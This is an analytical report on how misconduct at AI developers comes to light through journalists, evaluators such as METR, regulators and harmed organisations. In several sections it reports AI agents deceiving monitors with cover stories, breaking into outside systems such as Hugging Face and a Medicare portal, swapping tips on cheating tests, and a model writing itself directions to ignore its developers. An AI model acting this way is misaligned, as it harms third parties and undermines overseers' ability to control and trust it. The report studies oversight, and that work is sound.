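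In April 2026 the *New Yorker* published a 16,000-word investigation of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Its reporters, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, interviewed more than 100 people and spoke with Altman more than a dozen times, according to their interview in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*. Tech Brew reported that they also had memos by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, took while he worked at OpenAI.

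The memos had helped to persuade OpenAI's board to fire Altman in 2023, a decision it reversed within days. Fortune (2025), drawing on work by the journalist Karen Hao, had already reported that both Sutskever and the former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had questioned whether Altman should lead the company. Farrow and Marantz added the documents, which let readers see what those doubts were based on.

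Marantz said they had found no single piece of conclusive evidence, only many smaller incidents that critics saw as a pattern. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the article's description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Some of the incidents are trivial. For example, colleagues remembered Altman claiming to be a champion table tennis player, which he says was probably a joke. Others are serious, including an allegation that he deceived board members and executives about the safety testing that some products required. If true, such deception would fit the definition of safety-relevant misconduct.

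OpenAI's leaders had also discussed a plan to offer its future technology to competing governments, perhaps to the highest bidder. OpenAI replied that the plan was one of many ideas and never went ahead. Some staff threatened to quit over it, but a company doesn't break any rule by discussing a reckless idea and then dropping it.

Amodei is now Altman's competitor, but he wrote the notes while he still worked at OpenAI. The rivalry between their companies therefore can't have shaped what he recorded, although it might affect how people use the notes today. Altman told the reporters that he had sometimes been too eager to please people and that he had changed. The article made much more of the evidence public but didn't settle what it proved. Eight days after the article appeared, a discussion with Farrow and Marantz closed by asking whether any of the legal issues could stop or correct OpenAI's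 course (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026), in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*).

### What the Axios sources described

The November 2026 Axios report on unreleased models relied almost entirely on insiders. Besides describing fears about release, sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared executives would put profit ahead of safety.

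Most of this is staff concern, and none of it proves misconduct. The sources did not point to a broken commitment or a false statement to a regulator. It would also be hard to accuse the companies of hiding the general problem, because their own senior staff had described it publicly. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment wrote that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security, which is some evidence against the charge that profit always comes first.

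The report could still help expose misconduct later. If either company had assured officials that it could reliably contain its internal models, the sources' accounts would give investigators a reason to ask for the test records. As of 5 December, the report has been out for less than two weeks, so it is too soon to judge what it will change.

### Where the press falls short

Even more than two dozen sources may not be independent. Several could have attended the same meeting or heard about the same test from one colleague. Readers can't tell which sources ran the tests and which only heard about them, and the reporter often can't say, because a description such as "a researcher who ran the containment tests" might identify one person. People who talk to the press are also likely to be more worried or unhappy than those who don't. Documents reduce these problems, so the Meta story is stronger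 than the Axios one on the narrow question of whether somebody did something wrong.

Companies often object that a source has something to gain. When *Fortune* was preparing its first critical article about Enron, Enron's chief executive called the reporter unethical for not doing more research. Three executives flew to New York to change her editors' minds, and the chairman complained that one of her sources would profit if the share price fell. *Fortune* published the article, which attracted little notice at the time. The chairman may have been right about the source, but the company was still a fraud. A source's motive is a good reason to check a claim more carefully, but it is weak evidence about whether the claim is true.

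Reporters also depend on the companies they cover. Dyck and colleagues note that a journalist with a reputation for exposing scandals may lose access to information, and so has some incentive to stay on good terms with the company. This pressure is probably weaker for a magazine writer who spends a year on one story than for a beat reporter who needs an interview at every product launch. Altman kept talking to Farrow and Marantz even though he must have expected a critical article.

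Technical mistakes are harder to guard against. The journalists at GIJN's meeting said one of their main challenges was that the technology changes faster than they can keep up with. For example, the claim that a model "hides its reasoning" could mean that the model wrote a false account to mislead its monitors, or only that it solved the problem without writing down the steps. The first would be much more alarming, and a company that had denied it would have much more to answer for. A reporter who confuses the two gives the company an easy way to dismiss the whole story.

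Small, dull violations get less press attention than they deserve. Among frauds that are exposed, the media uncover a higher share of the larger ones, and Miller found that the press was clearly biased in the kinds of company it chose to scrutinise. OpenAI and Anthropic are now famous enough that even a missing risk tier can make a story in *Fortune*, though in that case a watchdog group had made the accusation. Reporters may never contact a less famous developer that leaves the same gap in its paperwork.

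## Auditors, independent evaluators and regulators

Unlike reporters, who choose their stories, auditors and regulators have to check companies regardless of public interest, and they have legal rights to information that newspapers lack. Even so, of the 152 frauds in the class-action study that someone other than the company revealed, auditors exposed only 16 and the SEC ten. AI developers now let outside organisations, known as independent evaluators, do some of the same work by testing their models or inspecting their safety practices. Few auditors, regulators or evaluators have much to gain from exposing a company, and some need its permission to keep checking it.

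### What an auditor loses by exposing a fraud

A company has to show its auditor its books, and the auditor is trained to understand them. But the chief executive of one of the four large accounting firms, quoted by Dyck and colleagues, said that an audit confirms the accuracy of a company's accounts "based on information that the company itself provides". If managers falsify that information well enough, an honest auditor can miss the fraud. Some frauds in the sample had nothing to do with accounting, so the auditor had little reason to come across them.

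An auditor who exposes a client's fraud may lose the client as a result. Half of those who exposed one lost the client in the same year, or within three months if the fraud came out late in the year. When someone else exposed the fraud, only 14% to 15% of auditors lost the client, and about 5% of large companies in general changed auditors in a year. With so few auditor cases, the true rate could be well above or below half, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

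The auditors may have wanted to leave, since a dishonest client puts them at risk. But US companies have to tell the SEC within five business days why they changed auditors, and in 91% of these cases the company had initiated the change. That looks like punishment, though the figure was the same when the company had revealed the fraud itself, so companies may formally end most of these relationships regardless of who revealed the fraud.

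The economists also looked at whether exposing a fraud wins an auditor new business, by studying how companies that were changing auditors chose among the main firms. A firm whose clients had 3.6 more large frauds over the previous three years, allowing for its market share, was 4.8% less likely to win the new client. If those frauds had led to corrected accounts, its chances were lower still. Among 368 companies that had lost Arthur Andersen as their auditor, a similar record reduced a firm's chances by 8.5%. Firms that had exposed frauds themselves did a little better than other firms with the same record, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

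So an auditor suffers when a client's fraud becomes public and gets no measurable credit for exposing it. It does better if the client quietly corrects the accounts before publishing them. Investors benefit from that too, but counts of exposed frauds omit these cases, so the auditors' share understates how much fraud they stop.

Before 2002, a company's managers usually chose its auditor, so audit firms had reason to keep them happy. The audit firm Andersen promoted a partner after the SEC had suspended him for improper conduct in the audit of Waste Management, a rubbish-collection company.

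### Why auditors exposed more after 2002

Auditors' share of exposures rose from 6% to 24% after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The later period includes only nine auditor cases, too few to separate the possible causes of the rise statistically, but the dates of the reforms help a little in distinguishing them.

Fear of liability best fits the timing of the rise. In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in the Enron investigation, and the firm collapsed. In October the profession approved a new standard, SAS 99, which gave auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud. Both came early enough to influence most later audits, and Dyck and colleagues consider the rise consistent with the new standard.

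The Act also moved the power to hire and fire the auditor from management to a committee of independent directors, so managers could no longer fire an auditor for exposing them. However, listed companies had until 2004 to comply, and the sample ends that year. If the rule was the main cause, auditors who exposed a fraud in the later period should also have kept their clients more often, but nine cases are too few to test that.

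Internal-control reviews are a weaker explanation for the nine cases. In these reviews, auditors check the procedures that should prevent false entries as well as the entries themselves, which ought to reveal more problems. But large companies needed the reviews only for financial years ending from mid-November 2004, so they could have contributed to very few of the cases, unless companies or their auditors found frauds while preparing for the reviews.

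A less flattering explanation is that Andersen's former clients all had to hire a new auditor. A new auditor can blame any fraud it finds on its predecessor, so it has much less to lose by exposing it. If this explains much of the rise, the auditors' share probably fell again once the new firms had been in place for a while.

The design of checks on AI developers depends on which explanation is right. If the cause was liability, evaluators should face penalties for what they miss. If it was the new committees, executives should not choose their companies' evaluators. If it was the change of auditor, companies should replace their evaluators regularly.

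### What Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators see

Groups such as METR examine questions that financial auditors have no reason to ask, such as how long an AI developer tested a model. METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, and has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

These arrangements began informally. Lucas Sato of METR defended the redactions in an earlier METR report for OpenAI. He said that they had not changed its conclusions and that such a review was reasonable for a public document that nobody intended as formal oversight.

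In early 2026 METR examined how AI agents might cause harm inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies could redact claims about themselves but could not veto the final report. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), they could also leave secretly at any point, because METR would have treated them as if they had never taken part. That term probably made it easier to recruit four competitors, but it also meant that a company could have withdrawn if METR was close to finding something it wanted to hide.

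The companies have since made stronger promises. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators among its staff. Later that month OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

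A pledge worded that way leaves most of the decisions to the company. The company could meet it by giving an on-site team access to every training log, or by having a consultant run one test on a finished model. Breaking the pledge would count as misconduct because it is a public commitment, but a company could keep it while showing an evaluator very little.

Under an arrangement announced on 15 October, Anthropic gives six METR staff company laptops, office space and internal tools, with roughly the access that its own risk teams have. It encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not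 reveal the redacted material. These terms appear in a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and it is in early talks with Hugging Face. Hugging Face's head of policy, Irene Solaiman, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Evaluators with access to a company's files may still not know which ones to examine.

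OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour; and Transluce and Goodfire, which both develop ways to understand how models work. OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), says that each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

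The agreed scope may matter more than the redactions. An assessor could do excellent research on a model's internal workings for a year and never see the meeting where managers decided to skip a test. A request to delay publication is weaker than a veto, but a delay of even a few weeks could push a critical finding past the model's release. However, OpenAI has brought in four organisations with different skills, and one may notice what another has missed.

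### What METR could publish about Anthropic

On 5 November METR published two documents about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

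Readers got this conclusion without most of the reasons for it. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, especially for people who think AI development is already too fast, but outsiders can't check whether it applied to every redaction.

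A right to redact anything non-public is much broader than the categories Anthropic described in October. METR started this work two months before that announcement, so the older terms may still have applied. METR did keep the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

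Redactions had caused less trouble earlier in the year. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) comments on each of five redactions and finds them broadly appropriate. In the four-company pilot, METR said that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. The change may be due to the subject, since a competitor has more use for details of how a company speeds up its research than for an argument that its model is unlikely to sabotage anything.

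The second November document comes closer to an exposure. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. METR could also read a private version, which was less certain and gave a central estimate of slightly under two. In it, Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher, but also called a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

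This was probably not misconduct, because the public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate and left out the uncertainty rather than a result. But only someone who had read both versions could have noticed the difference. If Anthropic had privately estimated a factor of three and told the public it was below two, METR could have caught that serious misstatement in the same way.

### How evaluators differ from auditors

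METR's income depends less on the companies it checks than an auditor's does. Most of its money comes from donors, and a small part comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on loss-of-control risks. METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, so Anthropic can't threaten it with the loss of a fee. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, though it does use large amounts of free model access provided by AI companies.

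Accenture's position is closer to that of a traditional audit firm. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture helps businesses and governments deploy AI, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. An evaluator with a large AI business has reasons not to alarm AI buyers. Andersen had a similar problem at Enron, where in 2000 it earned slightly more from consulting and other services than from the audit.

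Social ties, like financial ones, can make an evaluator lenient. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR would probably fail the independence test that the law applies to accountants, has too few staff, and has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot withdraw.

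The complaint about staffing is hard to dismiss. Two and a half people for eleven weeks is about half a year of one person's work, surely a small fraction of the work an audit firm would do for a company of Anthropic's size. The social ties are a fair concern too, although few people both understand these systems well enough to evaluate them and have no friends at the companies that build them.

METR's record so far gives some reason to doubt that these ties have silenced it. In May a review by METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of its models automating AI research. METR later published an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's changes, along with the original and a list of the differences. Five months after the criticism, Anthropic gave METR more access. Half of the whistleblowing auditors fared worse, but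 METR had criticised an argument rather than accused the company of breaking the law, and nobody knows how Anthropic would respond to such an accusation.

If METR lost access, it would lose no fee, but it could no longer do this part of its work. An auditor that loses a client can look for another among thousands of companies, but METR has only a handful of frontier developers to study.

Accounting rules also give auditors something definite to check. They specify when a company may record a sale, for example, so an auditor can say that a figure is wrong. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, warns in a September essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), that talk of auditing AI safety is premature because companies don't make structured, standardised claims that an outsider could clearly verify or refute. There are also no settled methods for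 measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Anthropic concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

Cotra's objection applies more to judging risk than to finding misconduct. An evaluator can check whether a company ran a test it had promised, or told a regulator the truth about the result, even though nobody may be able to prove that the model is safe. The Midas Project noticed that OpenAI's documents lacked the tiers OpenAI's own framework called for, and it didn't need a theory of AI risk to do so. Evaluators with internal access should be able to check many more such promises, if their terms allow it and they make time. METR's largest published assessment at Anthropic was about the speed of research, which is important but seldom a question of compliance.

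Auditors also have clearer instructions for what to do when they find misconduct. Since 1995, US law has required the auditor of a listed company to tell management about a likely illegal act and make sure the audit committee knows. If the act is material and the directors fail to deal with it, the auditor may have to report to the full board, which then has one business day to inform the SEC. If the board does not, the auditor must send its report to the SEC itself, even if it resigns. Investors can also sue an auditor over a misleading audit.

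Suppose a METR researcher at Anthropic discovers that a team skipped a test the company's framework requires. METR can publish the finding, and Anthropic cannot veto it, although it might be able to redact details. But US law has no procedure like the auditor's for taking the finding to the California Attorney General if the company does nothing. Amodei's commitment, which Gyges quotes, has the evaluators "report incidents" but does not specify who receives the reports. California's protection for safety employees would not obviously cover the researcher either, because Anthropic does not employ her.

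Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation. Whatever the true reason, the dismissal may have made some of his former colleagues more careful about what they tell evaluators.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. Those examiners have more power, because a bank can't ask them to leave, and METR can't order Anthropic to do anything. But METR can tell the public what it found, while bank examiners report mainly to the regulator and US law keeps most of their findings confidential. For exposing misconduct, METR's freedom to speak may be more useful than the examiners' power.

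### What officials can demand

Most of the new AI laws require developers to send information to officials, but few let officials inspect developers directly. The table combines the terms from Kodama and Chen's guide and the US framework.

| Rules | Deadline for reporting incidents | What else officials can get |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
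| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Largely as in California, but developers must publish more detailed frameworks |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice, enforceable since August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Information on request, and access to models for testing |
| US voluntary framework, ordered in June 2026 | None | Access to leading models up to 30 days before release |

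Under the European Code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). It has ten days to report a death and fifteen to report other serious harm. It must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report explaining the root cause within 60 days after that. A company that hides something in its first report has to keep its account consistent in several later ones.

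The European AI Office can also demand access to test a model, so it depends less on the company's word than officials in California do. Companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, have to show in other ways that they comply with the Act, and according to the EU's guidelines they should expect more requests for information and access. Signatories also commit to bringing in independent external evaluators for each new model, unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. At least on paper, European rules therefore already require more than the White House accord does.

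SB 53 relies heavily on what developers choose to tell the state. The attorney general can issue subpoenas under his general powers, but he needs a reason to suspect something. The statute's fines apply only to large developers, so a company with less than $500 million in revenue must report a critical incident but faces no such fine if it doesn't. For the smallest of the large developers, the maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. In the EU, the maximum fine for these models is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

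Incident reports are better at revealing accidents than misconduct. A company that has broken a promise is unlikely to report itself, and it can report only what it has noticed. The duty to report still helps indirectly, because failing to report is itself a violation. If an employee later leaks evidence of an incident, officials can check whether the company reported it on time, and they don't have to prove that the incident itself broke any rule.

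Under the federal framework, officials get a chance to test models, but the public learns very little. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) notes that the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet in June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until July. *The Information* reported that in November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. If federal testers discovered that a developer had lied about a model, they could perhaps keep the model off the market without telling anyone why.

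### Finding a violation or punishing one

Regulators often get credit for cases that somebody else began. The SEC acted on every fraud in Miller's study of the press, but publications had printed the allegations first in 29% of them. In the class-action study, the SEC's share of exposures rose from 5% before the 2002 Act to 10% after it, but those shares represent only about six cases before and four after.

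Industry regulators did better, partly by accident. Dyck and colleagues give the example of Schein Pharmaceutical, whose regulator had been investigating matters unrelated to the company's finances. An official who regularly inspects a factory has many chances to notice false paperwork. Few government officials inspect AI developers in this way. The closest equivalent may be an agency that comes across AI misconduct while investigating something else, such as privacy or child safety.

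In the best-known AI cases, officials have mostly acted on what others had already made public. Forty-four attorneys general wrote to AI companies about chatbots and children after Reuters published Meta's rules. A watchdog group, not a state agency, publicly accused OpenAI over its missing risk tiers. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in four months after the company announced it.

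That lawsuit alleges that OpenAI admitted far more losses of control to the attorney general's office than it had disclosed publicly, which may count as a regulator's own discovery. If we treat the break-in and everything that followed as one case, the attorney general was not the first revealer, because the exposure began before he became involved. But if OpenAI misled the public about how often it lost control of its models, that would be separate misconduct, and his complaint seems to have brought it to light. OpenAI was the originating source because it held the information, but it gave the larger number to an official who could demand answers.

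I would lean towards counting it separately.

The alleged concealment is separate from the break-in, and Hugging Face could not have discovered any concealment from its own servers. The allegation remains unproven.

Even when others discover the misconduct, an official investigation can produce evidence that no reporter or evaluator could obtain. Penalties also give employees reason to think that speaking up will achieve something. But an agency that waits for others to bring it cases will find fewer if they stop doing so.

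The public record may also understate what regulators have found. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the AI Office has had its enforcement powers for only four months. The AI Office may already have received answers to its first requests that contradict a company's public statements. California's confidential incident reports could contain violations the public has not heard of.

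## Harmed organisations, outside researchers, investors and company disclosures

Hugging Face was able to expose the most serious known AI incident of 2026, without a source inside OpenAI or the power to demand its documents, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers. Over the next ten weeks, the public learned of three more cases in which OpenAI's agents had misused other people's websites. As far as anyone has reported, none of those victims had noticed the misuse on their own.

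### How four incidents came out

In all four cases OpenAI was training or testing the agents, and nobody had told them to attack outside systems. The Medicare dates are in Australian time.

| Where | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | Who made it public | Time until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | About 11–12 July | Linked it to its own models on 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI named itself on 21 July | About 5 days, or 10 for the culprit |
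| German wiki | May and June | Not stated; staff say they had known for weeks by 4 September | Outside researchers and Reuters on 4 September | Two to four months |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Australia's prime minister on 24 September | 97 days |
| US government websites | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI and the research lab Transluce on 25 September | Unknown |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared within days of the break-in. The company had reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 logged events and knew that an AI system had carried it out, but not which system or whose it was. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and linked it to the break-in the next day. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

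Hugging Face disclosed that it had been broken into, and OpenAI identified the culprit. As Koch stresses, OpenAI spoke only after Hugging Face had. But OpenAI came forward two days after noticing the activity, and Hugging Face's announcement had not named OpenAI.

The German case took much longer to come to light. DseWiki, a site for programmers, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI's agents then used it for two months as a message board to swap tips on cheating in the company's tests. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports more than 15,000 edits, while SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) gives roughly 17,000 posts. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history and published their findings on 4 September.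 OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day.

Reuters, which broke the story that day, cited unnamed OpenAI employees who said they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*. An edit history could not have shown either of these things. OpenAI later denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but that denial does not address the allegation about executives.

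Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out an unusually exact timeline of the breach, drawn from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. An agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and testing runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tips from the public. Staff there first saw the message a day and a half later.

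The prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email. Anthony Albanese then described it in a speech at the United Nations and told Altman he was disappointed by the late disclosure (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026). Albanese said no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

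The speech came 97 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to notice the breach and another 29 to tell Australia. The Australian government took the remaining 14, and the documents show its staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. Albanese made the breach public, but OpenAI's email had started the exposure, so OpenAI was the first revealer under the definitions used here.

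The activity on US government websites seems to have been the least serious of the four. OpenAI said its agents had used two SEC sites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways but had reached only public information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026). On the same day, Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website.

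### Was the late reporting misconduct?

OpenAI's late reporting of the break-ins is a separate issue from the break-ins themselves. Whether it was misconduct depends on whether OpenAI had a duty to report sooner and whether it misled anyone in the meantime.

No US law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki episode, according to Nolan. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told her that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover such events. European law might cover them, since it sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent a report about the wiki, but would not say when OpenAI sent it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI met the deadline, or whether the wiki counted as a serious incident.

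After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer, which is unhelpful but different from giving a false answer. In a public update on 28 July, OpenAI wrote that it had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack, but that its models had used exposed passwords or keys on a few other accounts during tests. Both statements could be true even if somebody at the company already knew about the wiki.

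The full technical report is harder to defend. Fortune (2026) described heavy pressure on OpenAI in July to say more, and the company published the report on 26 August, according to *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* (Washenko, 2026). OpenAI listed two episodes as relevant earlier activity, one in May and one in early July, both involving software inside the company. If the staff who spoke to Reuters are right, some people at OpenAI probably knew by then that agents had also been active on an outside website in May and June. A reader could easily have concluded from the list that the earlier problems had been confined to OpenAI's own systems.

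In its statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI explained that it saw the wiki episode as misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) and as similar to examples it had already published. It also said the industry had no clear standard for reporting cases that don't look like ordinary security incidents.

This is a reasonable account of thousands of odd posts on a nearly dead wiki, but it doesn't fit the Medicare breach well, because an agent took non-public data from a government system and the agency had a security hole it didn't know about. Altman's only comment on the delays in general was that the company had not been as fast as it would have liked. The technical report conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but Gizmodo takes that to mean sooner action to stop the agents rather than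 to tell the public.

The evidence of slow and selective reporting is strong, but whether that reporting broke any binding duty is still unknown. The answer may depend mostly on dates that the European Commission has not released.

### The 19 cases OpenAI published itself

On 16 September, twelve days after the wiki story, OpenAI published six more cases and a procedure for reporting future ones. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the procedure. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and OpenAI will publish it within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases involving third parties can take longer.

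That exception makes sense, because a company should not publicise a security flaw in someone else's website before the owner has fixed it. However, it makes the deadlines loosest when someone outside OpenAI was affected. An employee who thinks the company is wrong to keep a case private can appeal to senior leadership, the same group that allegedly pressed staff to keep quiet about the wiki. Still, the deadlines are now a public commitment, so ignoring them would be misconduct, whereas the slow reporting of the summer may not have been.

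By mid-October the list had grown to 19 cases, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not discover or disclose these cases until months later. In one case, an agent made a payment from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. In another, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. The AI model that graded this agent's work did not consistently flag this behaviour, so OpenAI's own checks can miss incidents it would need to disclose. Forlini dates the earliest of the 19 cases to January, while Fried and Sabin place one in the previous October.

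OpenAI published after outside pressure. It set up the page after the Hugging Face attack and promised the new procedure only once Reuters had exposed the wiki. ABC News reported that several competitors also disclosed incidents in the weeks after the attack. This resembles the older fraud cases, in which companies mostly confessed during a crisis or after a change of management.

But pressure doesn't fully explain what OpenAI disclosed. Some of the cases happened entirely inside the company, where no victim or outside researcher could have found them. In one, an unreleased model wrote notes to itself that included directions to ignore its developers' messages. OpenAI could have kept that case quiet at very little risk.

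OpenAI has also volunteered other bad news. thezvi, a newsletter about AI, gives the company credit for pausing internal use of a model so that it could build new safeguards, and for then explaining why in detail. Another newsletter, ninzaverse, reports that OpenAI admitted breaking one of its own safety rules for months while training at least seven released models. An internal tool had caught the lapse, and three outside groups reviewed a draft of the disclosure before publication. Of these disclosures, this comes closest to a company confessing to misconduct that nobody else could have proved.

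Disclosure also seems to have become faster. OpenAI's page listed a case from 6 October within ten days. But the deadlines can only help after somebody notices a case, and for most of the 19 cases, much of the delay came before that.

### What a victim can see

A developer controls its test records, internal messages and unreleased models, but not the traces that an agent leaves on other people's machines. Hugging Face could study its own logs without OpenAI's permission, and its staff had no OpenAI shares to lose or exit agreement to break. It also had a good reason to report the break-in, because its users needed to change any passwords or keys that the attacker might have taken. The main drawback was the embarrassment of admitting that its defences had failed.

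However, a victim has to be monitoring its systems to notice an intrusion. Hugging Face is a technology company with a security team and an AI system that scans for unusual activity, but it still had trouble analysing the attack. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the material because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. It finished the work with GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers. A small charity or a town council might not have noticed the intrusion, and if it had, it would probably have been unable to complete the analysis.

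Hugging Face was the only victim in the four cases to discover the incident itself. Services Australia learned of its incident from an email the culprit sent. The Department of Education told reporters that it had found no evidence of any impact, which may well be right, since the attempt failed. As agents get better at avoiding detection, fewer victims may be able to discover incidents themselves.

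Even an organisation that notices it has been harmed can see only part of what happened. Hugging Face's logs, for example, recorded what the agents did but not why. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep information such as an agent's activity logs and written reasoning, and give it to investigators on request, because public reports rarely contain it.

Some misconduct has no immediate victim. Suppose a developer promises four weeks of testing for a dangerous capability, stops after four days and reports that the model passed. If the model is harmless, nobody outside the company is hurt and no outside server records anything. If it is dangerous, the harm may come a year later, and the people harmed will have no reason to connect it with a test they never heard of. Misstating a test result can likewise leave no immediate victim. The problems with unreleased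 models that sources described to Mills also had no outside witnesses, so without those sources the public would know much less about them.

Individuals are in much the same position. Thongbue Wongbandue's family could read his conversations with Meta's chatbot, but not the company's internal rules for it.

### Outside researchers and watchdog groups

Researchers can sometimes find traces that victims have missed. Five days after its first findings on US government websites, Transluce and researchers from several other organisations published a longer report, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026). They used records from a website-scanning service and a Portuguese web archive, which the agents had used to reach other sites. They found two crude, unsuccessful hacking attempts, one of them against Canada's national archive, and aggressive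 probing of sites belonging to the White House, several federal departments and five states. They saw no sign that the agents had obtained anything that was not already public.

This kind of work needs no access to the developer, so the developer can't prevent it by refusing to cooperate. But attribution is difficult. Transluce said that some of the activity was not clearly OpenAI's, and only the company's own logs could show whether it was. Transluce had taken some of its findings to OpenAI, so the two disclosures on 25 September were not wholly independent.

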